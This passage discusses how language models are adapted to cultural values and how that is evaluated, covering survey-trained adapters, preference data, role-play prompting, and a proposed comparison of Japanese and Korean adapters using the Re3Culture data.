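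Scenarios such as those in NormAd show a model what is acceptable in a particular situation, which is closer to what a user needs, but somebody has to decide what the norm is, and one rule of thumb can't represent a community whose members disagree about it. Survey answers can represent that disagreement if the developer keeps the whole response distribution, which Yao and colleagues did not do for their WVS adapters.

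Human ratings of chatbot responses don't solve the problem either. Yao and colleagues examined 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects in which users had explained why they preferred some responses to others. Users mentioned agreement with their values in only 11.4% of the explanations, and helpfulness in 55.7%. A model trained on such preferences would mostly learn what makes a response helpful. The researchers therefore recommend asking people directly which values guided a response, as they did for Re3Culture.

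None of the adapted models was an adequate substitute for people. Asking models to play a member of the culture brought the general-purpose, regional and fine-tuned ones closer to participants' questionnaire answers, but a random part of the human sample was still a much better guide to the whole community. For general-purpose models, role play improved the match on Hofstede's questionnaire but not consistently on the open-ended questions. That result concerns prompting, not training, but it is a reason to doubt that a better questionnaire score means better answers in concrete situations.

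Re3Culture makes a more direct test of survey training possible. A developer could train one adapter on Japanese survey answers and another on South Korean answers to the same questions, then compare both adapters' responses with what Japanese participants wrote about concrete situations. Since both adapters would have had the same practice with the format, a closer match from the Japanese adapter would be good evidence that knowledge of Japanese values had carried over. If the Japanese adapter came no closer, an improvement over the untrained model would be weak evidence of this.
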